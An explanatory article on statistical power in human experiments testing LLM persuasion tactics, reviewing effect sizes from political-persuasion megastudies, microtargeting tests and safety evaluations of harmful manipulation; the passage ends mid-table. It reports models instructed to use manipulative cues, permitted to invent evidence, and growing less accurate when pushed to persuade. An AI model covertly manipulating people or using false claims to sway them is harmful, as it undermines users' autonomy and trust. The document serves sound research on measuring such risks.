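# Statistical power and effect sizes in human tests of AI persuasion tactics

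## What a persuasion experiment measures and what statistical power means

A persuasion experiment is a randomised study of how much a message or conversation changes what people think. Since 2022, researchers have run many such experiments with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues surveyed this work in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* and found that LLMs often persuade people about as well as human writers and speakers do, and sometimes better. Many of the experiments compare tactics, which are ways of persuading that researchers can assign at random, such as giving facts, telling stories or appealing to the listener's values. A message is a specific text that uses a tactic.

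Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would rarely produce) when the tactic has an effect of a stated size. It depends heavily on the number of participants. Persuasion tactics usually shift responses by a few points on a 100-point scale, so an experiment with too few people will probably find no significant effect even if the tactic works.

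Researchers usually test a tactic on people because it already looks promising, either because it moved simulated users (LLMs that play the part of people) or because a theory of persuasion recommends it. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried seven tactics for promoting environmentally friendly behaviour on 15,000 simulated people, then tested the four that did best on 1,129 Americans. After a chat with a standard chatbot, support for climate policy rose by about 10 points out of 100 among fully simulated people, by 5 points among simulations built from the real participants' profiles, and by 1.4 points among the real participants. The simulations did not predict the ranking of the tactics either. Across the four tactics, the final policy scores of simulated and real people had a correlation of −0.91. Four data points are too few to show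 much, but they give no reason to trust the simulated ranking.

Little change in people's responses is reassuring in a test for harmful manipulation, though it would be disappointing in a test of an environmental campaign. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four domains of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and automated machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its experiments with human participants as the foundation for testing Gemini 3 Pro for that risk. People can easily take a null result, one with no statistically significant difference, to mean that a model or tactic is safe. But a null result can occur either because the tactic has no effect or because the test was too small to detect its effect.

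In DeepMind's experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave one version of a model explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, and another version only a covert goal. They often found no significant difference in how many participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. They conclude only that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful. To conclude that the cues have no effect, a reader would need to know how large a difference the tests could have missed.

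### One experiment from recruitment to result

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with the same basic design, using a total of 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant passed a short writing test and gave some demographic details, then rated three statements about a randomly chosen political issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box.

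The computer then randomly assigned each volunteer to chat with an LLM or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In two of the experiments, some volunteers read a 200-word AI-written message instead of chatting. For those who chatted, the computer also randomly assigned the model and one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Seven of these described a tactic or a mixture of tactics, and the eighth, the basic prompt, only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Chats ran for two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the volunteer rated the same statements again.

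The persuasive effect is the average final agreement of the people exposed to persuasion minus that of the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, it was 9.4 points. Because people who agree with a position may not act on it, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures attitudes and behaviour separately.

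Although everyone answered both before and after, the experiment still needs a control group because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. They may think the issue over, guess what the researchers hope to see, or have clicked carelessly the first time. Researchers want to measure the difference between the answer a person gives after exposure and the answer the same person would have given without it. No one can observe both, which *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) treats as a problem of missing data. Researchers therefore use the control group's average in place of the missing answers. This is valid because, under random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the exposure.

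The effect a persuasion experiment measures depends heavily on what the control group does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), it chatted with the bot about travel, which cancels out any effect of merely talking to a chatbot. This was a sensible precaution because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots. Doudkin and colleagues gave their control group a persuasive text, and Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards. Both teams therefore measured what a chat adds beyond persuasive text, which is a different and smaller effect than that of a chat compared with no persuasion. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model with only a covert goal strengthened people's beliefs on health topics less often than the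 cards did. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the cards were unusually persuasive on those topics, so the model may well have persuaded people, even though it did so less often than the cards.

Dropout can also bias the comparison. If a tactic annoys some people and they leave, those who remain will look more persuadable than the group originally assigned to it. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some sign that the rate differed between conditions. The team repeated the analysis after replacing each missing final answer with the person's initial one, and the main results held.

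### Standard error, confidence interval and power

A simpler experiment might have one exposed group and one control group of 100 people each. In this example, the tactic truly raises agreement by 5 points, and the standard deviation (SD) is 25 points. The SD describes how far individual answers typically lie from their average. The standardised effect, d, is the persuasive effect divided by the SD, here 5/25 = 0.2. Researchers use d to compare studies with different answer scales.

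The experiment will not return exactly 5 points, because a different draw of 200 people would give different averages. The standard error is the typical size of this variation from one repetition to the next. For the average of one group it is 25/√100 = 2.5 points. Both groups contribute error to the difference between them, and the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

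standard error of the difference = √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 25 × √(2/100) ≈ 3.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and such intervals contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the estimate is 5 points, the interval runs from about −2 to 12. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the result is not significant. It also includes the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations with LLMs, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as that of an average AI conversation.

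A false positive is a significant result for a tactic that has no effect, and the 95% convention limits these to 5% of experiments on such tactics. A false negative is a nonsignificant result for a tactic that works. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true effect is a given size. In the example, an estimate must exceed 6.9 points (1.96 × 3.5) to be significant. The true effect is smaller than that, so the result is significant only when chance inflates the estimate enough, which happens about 29% of the time. About seven in ten such experiments would miss a tactic that works, so a small pilot can make the tactic look harmless.

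The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. In the table, the number of people in the example quadruples twice, while the SD stays at 25 points.

| People per group | Standard error of the difference | Power for a true effect of 5 points | Power for a true effect of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 29% | 9% |
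| 400 | 1.8 points | 81% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 0.9 points | over 99% | 62% |

Statistical power depends on the effect size. An experiment with 400 people per group is well powered to detect an effect of 5 points but badly powered to detect one of 2, so calling it "well powered" means little unless the effect size is given. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, use the rule that 80% power requires a true effect at least 2.8 times the standard error. With 400 people per group, 5 points is just over that threshold. Solving the rule for the number of people gives the usual sample-size formula.

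### Three comparisons

An experiment on persuasion tactics can compare exposure with no exposure, compare one tactic with another, or test whether a tactic's advantage differs between models or groups of people. A sample large enough for one of these comparisons can be far too small for another.

Comparing people exposed to AI persuasion with people who were not shows whether persuasion happened at all. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 9.4-point effect this way, and detecting an effect of that size does not require an enormous sample.

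When an experiment compares two tactics, both groups receive persuasion, so the difference between them is smaller than the difference between a persuaded group and a control group. The most effective tactic that Hackenburg and colleagues tried was instructing the model to give facts and evidence, and it beat the basic prompt by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.8. Their estimate was this precise because they had more than 91,000 conversations. With 400 people per tactic, the power to detect a difference of that size would be only about one in four.

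Testing each tactic against the control group and seeing which effect is significant does not show which tactic is better. Suppose there are 400 people in each group, and facts raise agreement by an estimated 5 points (interval 1.5 to 8.5) while stories raise it by 3 (−0.5 to 6.5). Only the effect of facts is significant. But the estimated difference between the tactics is 2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.5, so either tactic could be better.

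When a tactic's advantage is larger in one condition than in another, statisticians call the difference between the two advantages an interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the advantage of facts and evidence over the other instructions was larger for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A tactic's advantage may also vary between groups of people. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines the conditional average treatment effect as the average effect among people who share given characteristics.

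Detecting an interaction usually takes many more people than detecting a main effect. If 800 people are split evenly between two tactics, the difference between the tactics has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the same 800 are also split evenly between two models, each of the four cells holds 200 people. All four averages contribute error to the interaction, so its standard error is 25 × √(4/200), or 3.5 points, twice as large. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects they modify. If one tactic's advantage is 5 points overall and differs by 2.5 points between the models, the researcher needs twice the precision again. This fourfold gain in precision takes 16 times as many people, or 12,800 instead of 800. Gelman and colleagues give the same factor of 16 as a reasonable working figure.

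### What an average effect can hide

Gelman and colleagues plot several very different sets of individual effects that have the same average. An average shift of 2 points could mean that every participant moved by 2 points, that one in ten moved by 20 and the rest did not move, or that 60% moved 10 points towards the message and 40% moved 10 points away from it. The difference matters when judging whether a tactic is dangerous, because one that shifts a tenth of its audience by 20 points may deserve more concern than one that shifts everyone by 2.

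A simple comparison of averages cannot distinguish these cases, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. The spread of the answers helps little. If one person in ten moves by 20 points, regardless of starting position, the standard deviation in the exposed group rises from 25 to about 25.7, and few experiments could distinguish that increase from chance.

People who plan experiments can also overestimate the average effect when they overlook variation between people. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who wanted to test a coronavirus drug on 126 patients, enough for 80% power if the drug raised survival by 25 percentage points. He thought this figure was conservative because he was confident that the drug would have a large effect if it worked. But each patient either survives or dies, so an average gain of 25 points could mean that the drug saves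 a quarter of all patients and makes no difference to the others. Someone who has watched a chatbot persuade a friend is prone to the same mistake. The friend may have moved 30 points, but the average that the experiment has to detect includes everyone who did not move.

The average effect also depends on who takes part. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 points among participants who disagreed with the model's position at the start. A team that recruited only opponents of a policy would probably report a larger effect for the same tactic.

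## The effect to expect from a single AI-written message

The 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 came mostly from conversations, and one written message usually changes opinions less. A planner can reasonably expect a 200-word message from an LLM to raise agreement with a policy by about 6 points out of 100, compared with reading nothing. For a message about a well-known politician, 1 or 2 points is more realistic, because campaign advertisements rarely achieve more. Both figures are for opinions people report in a survey immediately after reading the message.

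### Campaign advertisements made by people

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they took a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote. On average, an advertisement moved the rating of its target candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (standard error 0.7).

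Coppock and colleagues found little sign that their small average effect combined some advertisements that worked very well with others that backfired. They estimate that the true effects on candidate ratings had an SD of 0.07 on the five-point scale, or just under 2 points out of 100. The weekly estimates varied far more, from almost −0.5 to 0.43 on the five-point scale (the second figure comes from an undated *Errata* to the paper), but most of that was chance variation in samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people.

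In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations paid the technology company Swayable to test their advertisements in experiments on eligible voters. The complete archive covers 617 advertisements, so selective publication cannot have inflated the averages. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for offices below the presidency, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The SDs of the true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, roughly half the average in each case. Tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts explained very little of this variation, and features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not in 2020.

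Experiments on real voting also tend to find small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with advertisements that appeared on people's screens more than 1.1 million times, then measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. They found a small effect and estimated it fairly precisely. They compare it with Kalla and Broockman's 2018 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of separate experiments), which also points to limited effects of campaign persuasion in general elections.

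### The 720-message megastudy

The most informative experiment on AI-written messages is reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It is a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments at once with a common outcome and control group. The researchers recruited 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024 and asked each for an opinion on one of ten policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before answering, 75% of participants read a message by one of 24 LLMs, 5% read a message by a human writer and 20% read nothing. The researchers measured participants' agreement as the average of their answers to four questions on a 0–100 scale.

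Two of the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest of their time. The other 22 were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The team used the same 10,000 examples to train all 22 to follow instructions, so that they would differ mainly in size. Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each stance, making 720 messages in all.

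A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The effect rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds 2.9.

All of these estimates match those in the preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024). The published version is more cautious about the shape of the relationship between model size and persuasiveness. It compares several curves and finds that a curve that levels off fits somewhat better than the logarithmic line. According to that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law curve implies that future models could gain as much as 5 points. In predicting results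 for models left out of the fitting, the two curves had average errors of 1.40 and 1.51 points, which gives little reason to prefer either forecast.

The figure of 5.77 points is probably too low for a strong model. The team gives the average size as 37.9 billion parameters and assumes 300 billion for the two strongest models, whose real size is unknown. If 5.77 points is the effect at the average size, a line with a slope of 1.26 reaches 8.4 points at 300 billion. The effect may be higher still, because the team centred the logarithms of the sizes. Since 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, the average logarithm corresponds to a model of less than 20 billion. If 5.77 points is the effect for a model of that size, the line passes 9 points at 300 billion. The team estimates a ceiling of about 12 points for models not trained to persuade.

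There are also reasons to plan for a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues on which people had been persuaded in an earlier experiment and on which neither party's supporters held extreme views on average. A randomly chosen political issue would probably give a smaller effect. The participants were also more liberal, Democratic and female than the country as a whole, and the team accepts that this could have inflated all the effects if such people are easier to persuade. Six points is therefore a sensible starting figure even for a strong model, and 8 to 10 is plausible when attitudes on the issue have plenty of room to shift.

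### How much the effect varies

The team separated true variation in the effects from sampling error. The true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 points between messages by the same model on the same issue, 2.32 between issues, and 0.98 between models of the same size. Among the issues, the messages moved people much more on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action. The estimate for variation between issues is rough, with an interval from 1.21 to 4.41, because the study covered only ten issues.

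A planner can use these figures to see how far a new result might lie from the average. The variances add up, and so does the square of the standard error of the average, which is 0.87 points. For one new message by a new model on a new issue:

SD of the likely effect = √(3.42² + 2.32² + 0.98² + 0.87²) ≈ 4.3 points.

If the true effects roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of such messages would have an effect between −3 and 14 points, and nearly one in ten would have no effect or move readers away from the position it argues for. The average over many messages on a new issue is more predictable, but could still be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

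The SD between messages is probably too high for modern models, because some of the models in the megastudy could barely write. The smallest, Pythia-70M, wrote incoherent messages that strayed off topic. The team gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. The two strongest models had perfect scores, and the team estimated that models averaging 2 points or less were not persuasive at all. Once the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness.

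Failures of this kind create variation between messages that is unrelated to the quality of the argument. Suppose a weak model stays on topic half the time, and each successful message moves readers by 6 points while each failure moves them by 0. The SD between its messages is then 3 points, even though the successful ones are all equally persuasive. The 14 smallest models wrote 420 of the 720 messages. The analysis gives less weight to messages that few people read, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. The main results held when the team left out Pythia-70M, but that removes only 30 messages and keeps the other small models.

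### Ranking models and ranking messages

Few people read any one message. About 19,500 people, three-quarters of the participants, were assigned to the AI conditions. They were split equally among four groups of models, so each group had about 4,900 readers. The group of small models contained 14 models, so each had about 350 readers. Each model had written 30 messages, which leaves about 12 readers per message. The two strongest models shared a group, so each had about 2,400 readers, or 80 per message. The preprint's dropout figures support the estimate for small models. Pythia-70M lost eight participants, or 2.17% of those assigned to it, so it began with about 370.

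The last column of the table shows how precisely the experiment measures the effect of one message. It assumes an SD of 25 points and about 520 people in the control group for each issue. The team adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which would make the real standard errors a little smaller.

| Source of the message | Number of models | People per model | People per message | Standard error for one message |
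|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (up to 7 billion parameters) | 14 | 350 | 12 | 7.3 points |
| Medium models (9–40 billion) | 6 | 810 | 27 | 4.9 points |
| Large models (69–72 billion) | 2 | 2,400 | 80 | 3.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2,400 | 80 | 3.0 points |
| Human writers | – | – | 130 | 2.5 points |

With 12 readers, the confidence interval for a message's effect extends 14 points in either direction, so the estimate is almost useless on its own. Among the messages by small models, about four-fifths of the variance in the estimated effects would be sampling error, so many of the highest scores would be due to luck. This makes a high score a poor reason to copy one of these messages as a template, though all 720 messages are public.

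Even messages by the strongest models are hard to rank. The estimated difference between two of them on the same issue has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it must reach almost 8 points to be significant. The true effects of two randomly drawn messages typically differ by only about 4 points, even if we assume the SD of 3.42 for true effects, which is probably too high.

The difference between the small models and the two strongest has a sampling error of only 0.5 points, because each group had about 4,900 readers. For individual models, the error varies by pair. It is 0.7 points between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which is precise enough to detect a difference of 2 points with 80% power. Between two small models it is 1.9 points, about twice the SD between models of the same size.

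### AI and human writers

None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The human messages were hard to beat because the researchers chose ten that had persuaded people in an earlier experiment.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in Hedges' g, which is the standardised effect d corrected for small samples, was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, AI's advantage would be half a point, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 in favour of AI.

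The true effect varies between the studies behind this average. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, so sampling error accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between the 12 estimates. If the estimates had equal weight, an I² of 76% and a pooled interval of this width would imply that the true effects have an SD of roughly 0.11, or almost 3 points on the same scale. With that much variation, AI could outperform people by 5 points in one setting and fall short by 5 in another.

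The studies had little in common beyond the comparison itself. Their models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their topics included vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions. Five of the 12 estimates come from conversations rather than single messages. Some studies measured attitudes, one measured whether people followed advice, and another asked people how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues tested model, topic and format one at a time, and none significantly explained the differences in results. Together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, but that analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the team warns that it may fit noise.

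The meta-analysis mainly justifies using results from human-written messages as a rough guide when planning a test on a topic that has no AI results. It does not show whether AI or a human writer would do better in a particular test. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 and professional political consultants did about equally well overall, though GPT-4 often did better when the message argued for a right-leaning position. They also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written can make it less persuasive, so the expected effect should be lower for a test with a visible label.

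All of this work used models that are now old. The megastudy tested models available in the spring of 2024, and the search for the meta-analysis ended in May 2025. Larger models may be only slightly more persuasive in a short message, since the strongest models of 2024 already wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Training models specifically to persuade could increase the effect more, but the megastudy did not test this. In the later conversation experiments, very small models trained for persuasion became as persuasive as large proprietary ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). If such training works equally well for written messages, the estimate of 6 points will be too low.

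### Messages tailored to the reader

An AI system can fit each political message to what the sender knows about the reader, a practice called microtargeting, and this might produce much larger effects. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this on 8,587 Americans and four issues. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote the messages on the spot. About 5,500 people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, 1,400 read a generic message, and 860 read a message tailored to attributes they did not have. A control group of 860 read nothing.

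The tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points on average and the generic ones by 6.20. The P-value for the difference is 0.226, which implies a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points in favour of the generic messages to 0.8 in favour of the tailored ones. A large average benefit from tailoring is therefore unlikely on these issues. Each additional personal attribute used in tailoring added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant.

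The averages combine issues with very different results. On sanctions against China, the generic messages moved people by 11.9 points and the tailored ones by 7.3, a significant difference. On digital privacy, the tailored messages had the larger effect, 8.0 points to 6.4, but the difference was not significant. Neither kind had much effect on support for renewable energy, which was already very high. Researchers who test an issue like that will find a small effect however good the message is.

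GPT-4 received different instructions for tailored and generic messages, so comparing the two mixes the effect of personal information with the effect of the instructions. Comparing messages based on correct attributes with messages based on false ones avoids this problem. Those based on correct attributes were 1.7 points more persuasive, and the P-value implies an interval from −0.6 to 4.1. Knowing the reader may have helped somewhat, but less than the attempt to tailor the message hurt. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

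Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Without evidence from a study more like their own, a planner has little reason to expect a larger effect from a personalised message.

### Why advertising in the field moves people less

Survey participants usually read the message they are given. In the experiments on the 2016 advertisements, 91% to 96% of people assigned to watch a campaign advertisement later reported having seen one, according to the *Errata*. Outside a survey, many people skip an advertisement or never come across it, and the average effect on the electorate includes all of them. Surveys also measure opinions within minutes of the message, but the effects of political messages tend to fade quickly and an election may be weeks away.

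These losses multiply. If a message moves its readers by 6 points, but only a quarter of the intended audience reads it and half of the effect remains on voting day, the average shift is 6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.75 points. The two proportions are illustrative, but even moderate losses can make a clear survey effect hard to detect in a field experiment. Moving an opinion about a policy may also be easier than changing a vote.

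A message's effect also depends on the competing messages people have seen. During a presidential campaign, people have already heard most of the arguments, and Coppock and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of one more advertisement on top of hundreds of thousands of broadcasts. An AI-written message about public pension plans may be the first argument on the subject that a participant has read.

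The survey figure is the one to use when planning a survey experiment, but the field figure helps a team decide how small an effect the experiment should be able to detect. Coppock and colleagues note that even the small effects of advertising could decide a close election, so a team concerned about elections may care about a tactic that adds less than a point.

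## The differences to expect between tactics and between models

When an LLM tries to persuade people in conversation, changing its tactic typically changes how far they move by about 1.5 points out of 100. The conversation moves them by roughly 7 to 11 points whichever tactic it uses. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 40 times as many people as detecting the 9.4-point average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Their three experiments were large enough to measure differences of less than a point, both between tactics and between models.

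### Three experiments and 42,357 people

The first experiment ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Most participants had two conversations, the first about one of ten policies and the second about a policy from a much longer list. Those assigned to persuasion talked to one of 13 models in the first conversation and to GPT-4o in the second. The second experiment, in March and April 2025, tested ways of training models to be more persuasive. The third, in April and May, compared GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Most people in the control groups chatted with an LLM about something unrelated to politics, such as dogs or mobile phones.

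To measure attitudes, the team asked how strongly people supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The score is the average of the three answers, with the second reversed. The team chose the ten policies for their moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move. This choice does not seem to have inflated the effects, since among people who also answered a follow-up survey, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points on the ten policies and by 9.0 on the longer list.

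The *Science* version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 participants, counting people once for each experiment they joined. According to the methods, 42,357 different people took part, based on their Prolific account numbers. The team analysed about 105,500 final scores, including those from the second conversations in the first experiment.

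Repeat participation could make the published standard errors too small, because the formula treats every response as independent. This probably has a negligible effect on comparisons between tactics. The team analysed each set of conversations separately before averaging the results, so each person should count only once in each calculation. The computer also assigned tactics afresh each time someone took part. A person who always gives high scores is therefore as likely to get one tactic as another, so on average those scores don't favour any tactic.

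If some people were consistently more persuaded by one tactic than another, that difference would not cancel out. But if the advantage of facts over the basic prompt varied between people with an SD of 5 points, the correct standard error would be only about 1% larger than the published one, even if everyone had taken part in all four sets of conversations.

There is no sign that people became harder to persuade once they knew what the study was about. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had effects of 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points in the three experiments. If no one joined the same experiment twice, nearly three-quarters of the participants in the second and third experiments had taken part before. The team had told them at the end that an AI was trying to persuade them, which could have made them warier.

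### The eight instructions

The basic prompt, which named no tactic, moved people by 8.34 points. The table shows how the other seven instructions compared with it. The averages combine four results, one for each conversation in the first experiment and one for each later experiment.

| Instruction to the model | Average difference from the basic prompt (95% interval) | Lowest and highest of the four results |
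|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 1.41 and 2.81 |
| Choose freely from the other six tactics | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 0.86 and 1.87 |
| Debate, combining many kinds of argument | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 0.72 and 1.97 |
| Point out that similar people agree (norms) | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | −0.91 and 0.54 |
| Tell stories about individuals | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | −0.80 and 0.75 |
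| Appeal to the person's moral values (moral reframing) | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | −1.82 and −0.25 |
| Ask about the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing) | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) | −3.47 and −0.68 |

The best and worst of the eight instructions are 3.8 points apart, but two picked at random differ by only about 1.5 points. The SD across all eight is about 1.2 points, compared with 3.4 points between messages by the same model on the same issue in the 720-message megastudy. Models that could barely write probably inflated the megastudy figure.

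Models used each instruction in about 10,000 conversations. This gives each difference a standard error of about 0.23 points, small enough to detect a true difference of 0.64 points with 80% power. A much smaller sample would have failed to detect most of the differences in the table. The second experiment had about 1,700 conversations per instruction, more than most persuasion studies can collect. Its estimates for debate (+0.72), moral reframing (−0.77) and deep canvassing (−0.69) all had the same sign as the averages, but none was statistically significant.

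The intervals in the table describe the average over these experiments, and the result of a new experiment could easily fall outside them. Deep canvassing, the clearest case, did 0.7 points worse than the basic prompt in the second set of conversations, which all used GPT-4o, and 3.5 points worse in the third experiment, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.4. The difference between those two results is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The effect of facts and evidence was more stable, although debate did slightly better than facts and evidence in the first set of conversations, which used mostly open models.

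Deep canvassing may have done badly because the model was told to draw out the person's views before making its case, in a conversation of at most ten turns. Human canvassers may also seem more sincere than a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their results apply to these tactics as LLMs carry them out, and do not show that the tactics are weak in general.

Comparing instructions is a fair test of tactics only if the models follow the instructions. The team asked GPT-4o to rate how much each tactic was present in 1,000 of the conversations. Under every instruction, the tactic the model was told to use had the highest average rating. No human raters checked these ratings, so they are only moderate evidence that the models followed the instructions.

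Dropout is less of a concern. It did not differ significantly between instructions in any of the four sets of conversations. Replacing missing final scores with people's initial ones reduced the advantage of facts and evidence only from 2.29 to 2.20 points.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the ranking of tactics mainly by information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 of these claims from the full set of messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average count correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

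To test the explanation, the team calculated the average number of claims and the average final attitude score for each instruction in each set of conversations. It then estimated the correlation between the two averages across the eight instructions, allowing for sampling error and for differences between the sets. The correlation was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be almost absent or almost perfect. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

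An interval this wide may seem odd after 91,000 conversations, but the correlation compares instructions and there are only eight of them. The usual approximation for a correlation r across n cases shows how much this matters. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

For r = 0.77 and n = 8, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.45. Converting the ends of the interval back to correlations gives 0.14 and 0.96. This calculation assumes that the team knew the average for each instruction exactly, as if it had tested an unlimited number of people. The result is still nearly as wide as the published interval, so recruiting more people would hardly narrow the published one. With 32 instructions and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.88.

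The team also estimates that each additional claim goes with 0.30 more points of persuasion, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.38. That interval may be too narrow. The published output for this estimate contains no term for the individual instruction, so the analysis seems to treat the 32 averages as independent, although they come from the same eight instructions in four settings.

The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is also a poor basis for prediction. When GPT-4o argued about the longer list of policies, the facts instruction added 6.4 claims and 2.7 points compared with the basic prompt, or about 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, the instruction added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. At 0.30 points per claim, the gain would have been more than 5 points. People may stop absorbing new claims after the first ten or so.

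Some tactics do not fit the explanation. In the third experiment, models made 12 claims per conversation under the norms instruction, almost three times as many as under the basic prompt, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. Telling people how many others agree produces plenty of checkable statistics, but these may not give people a reason to change their minds.

The evidence is stronger that information matters in some broader sense. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot from the conversation. Across the eight instructions, this rating correlated with persuasion at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. In a separate analysis of all the conditions, including different models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that their developers had trained for conversation.

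Even a perfect correlation would not show that claims cause persuasion. The team randomly assigned instructions, and an instruction changes much more than the number of claims. The facts instruction also told the model to anticipate misconceptions, use analogies and build a logical case. A more direct test would use instructions that differ only in how many claims the model may make.

The claims do not have to be true to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It is less clear whether falsehood itself persuades. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B that it could invent evidence, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than under the ordinary facts instruction, with an interval from 1.7 points less to 0.3 points more. But this permission reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5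 percentage points, so the comparison was a weak test of whether lying adds to persuasion.

### When a tactic's advantage depends on the model

The advantage of facts and evidence was much larger for some models than for others. The table gives the persuasive effects in the third experiment, compared with the control group.

| Model | Effect with the other seven instructions | Effect with the facts instruction | Difference | Extra claims with the facts instruction |
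|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 | 7.9 |
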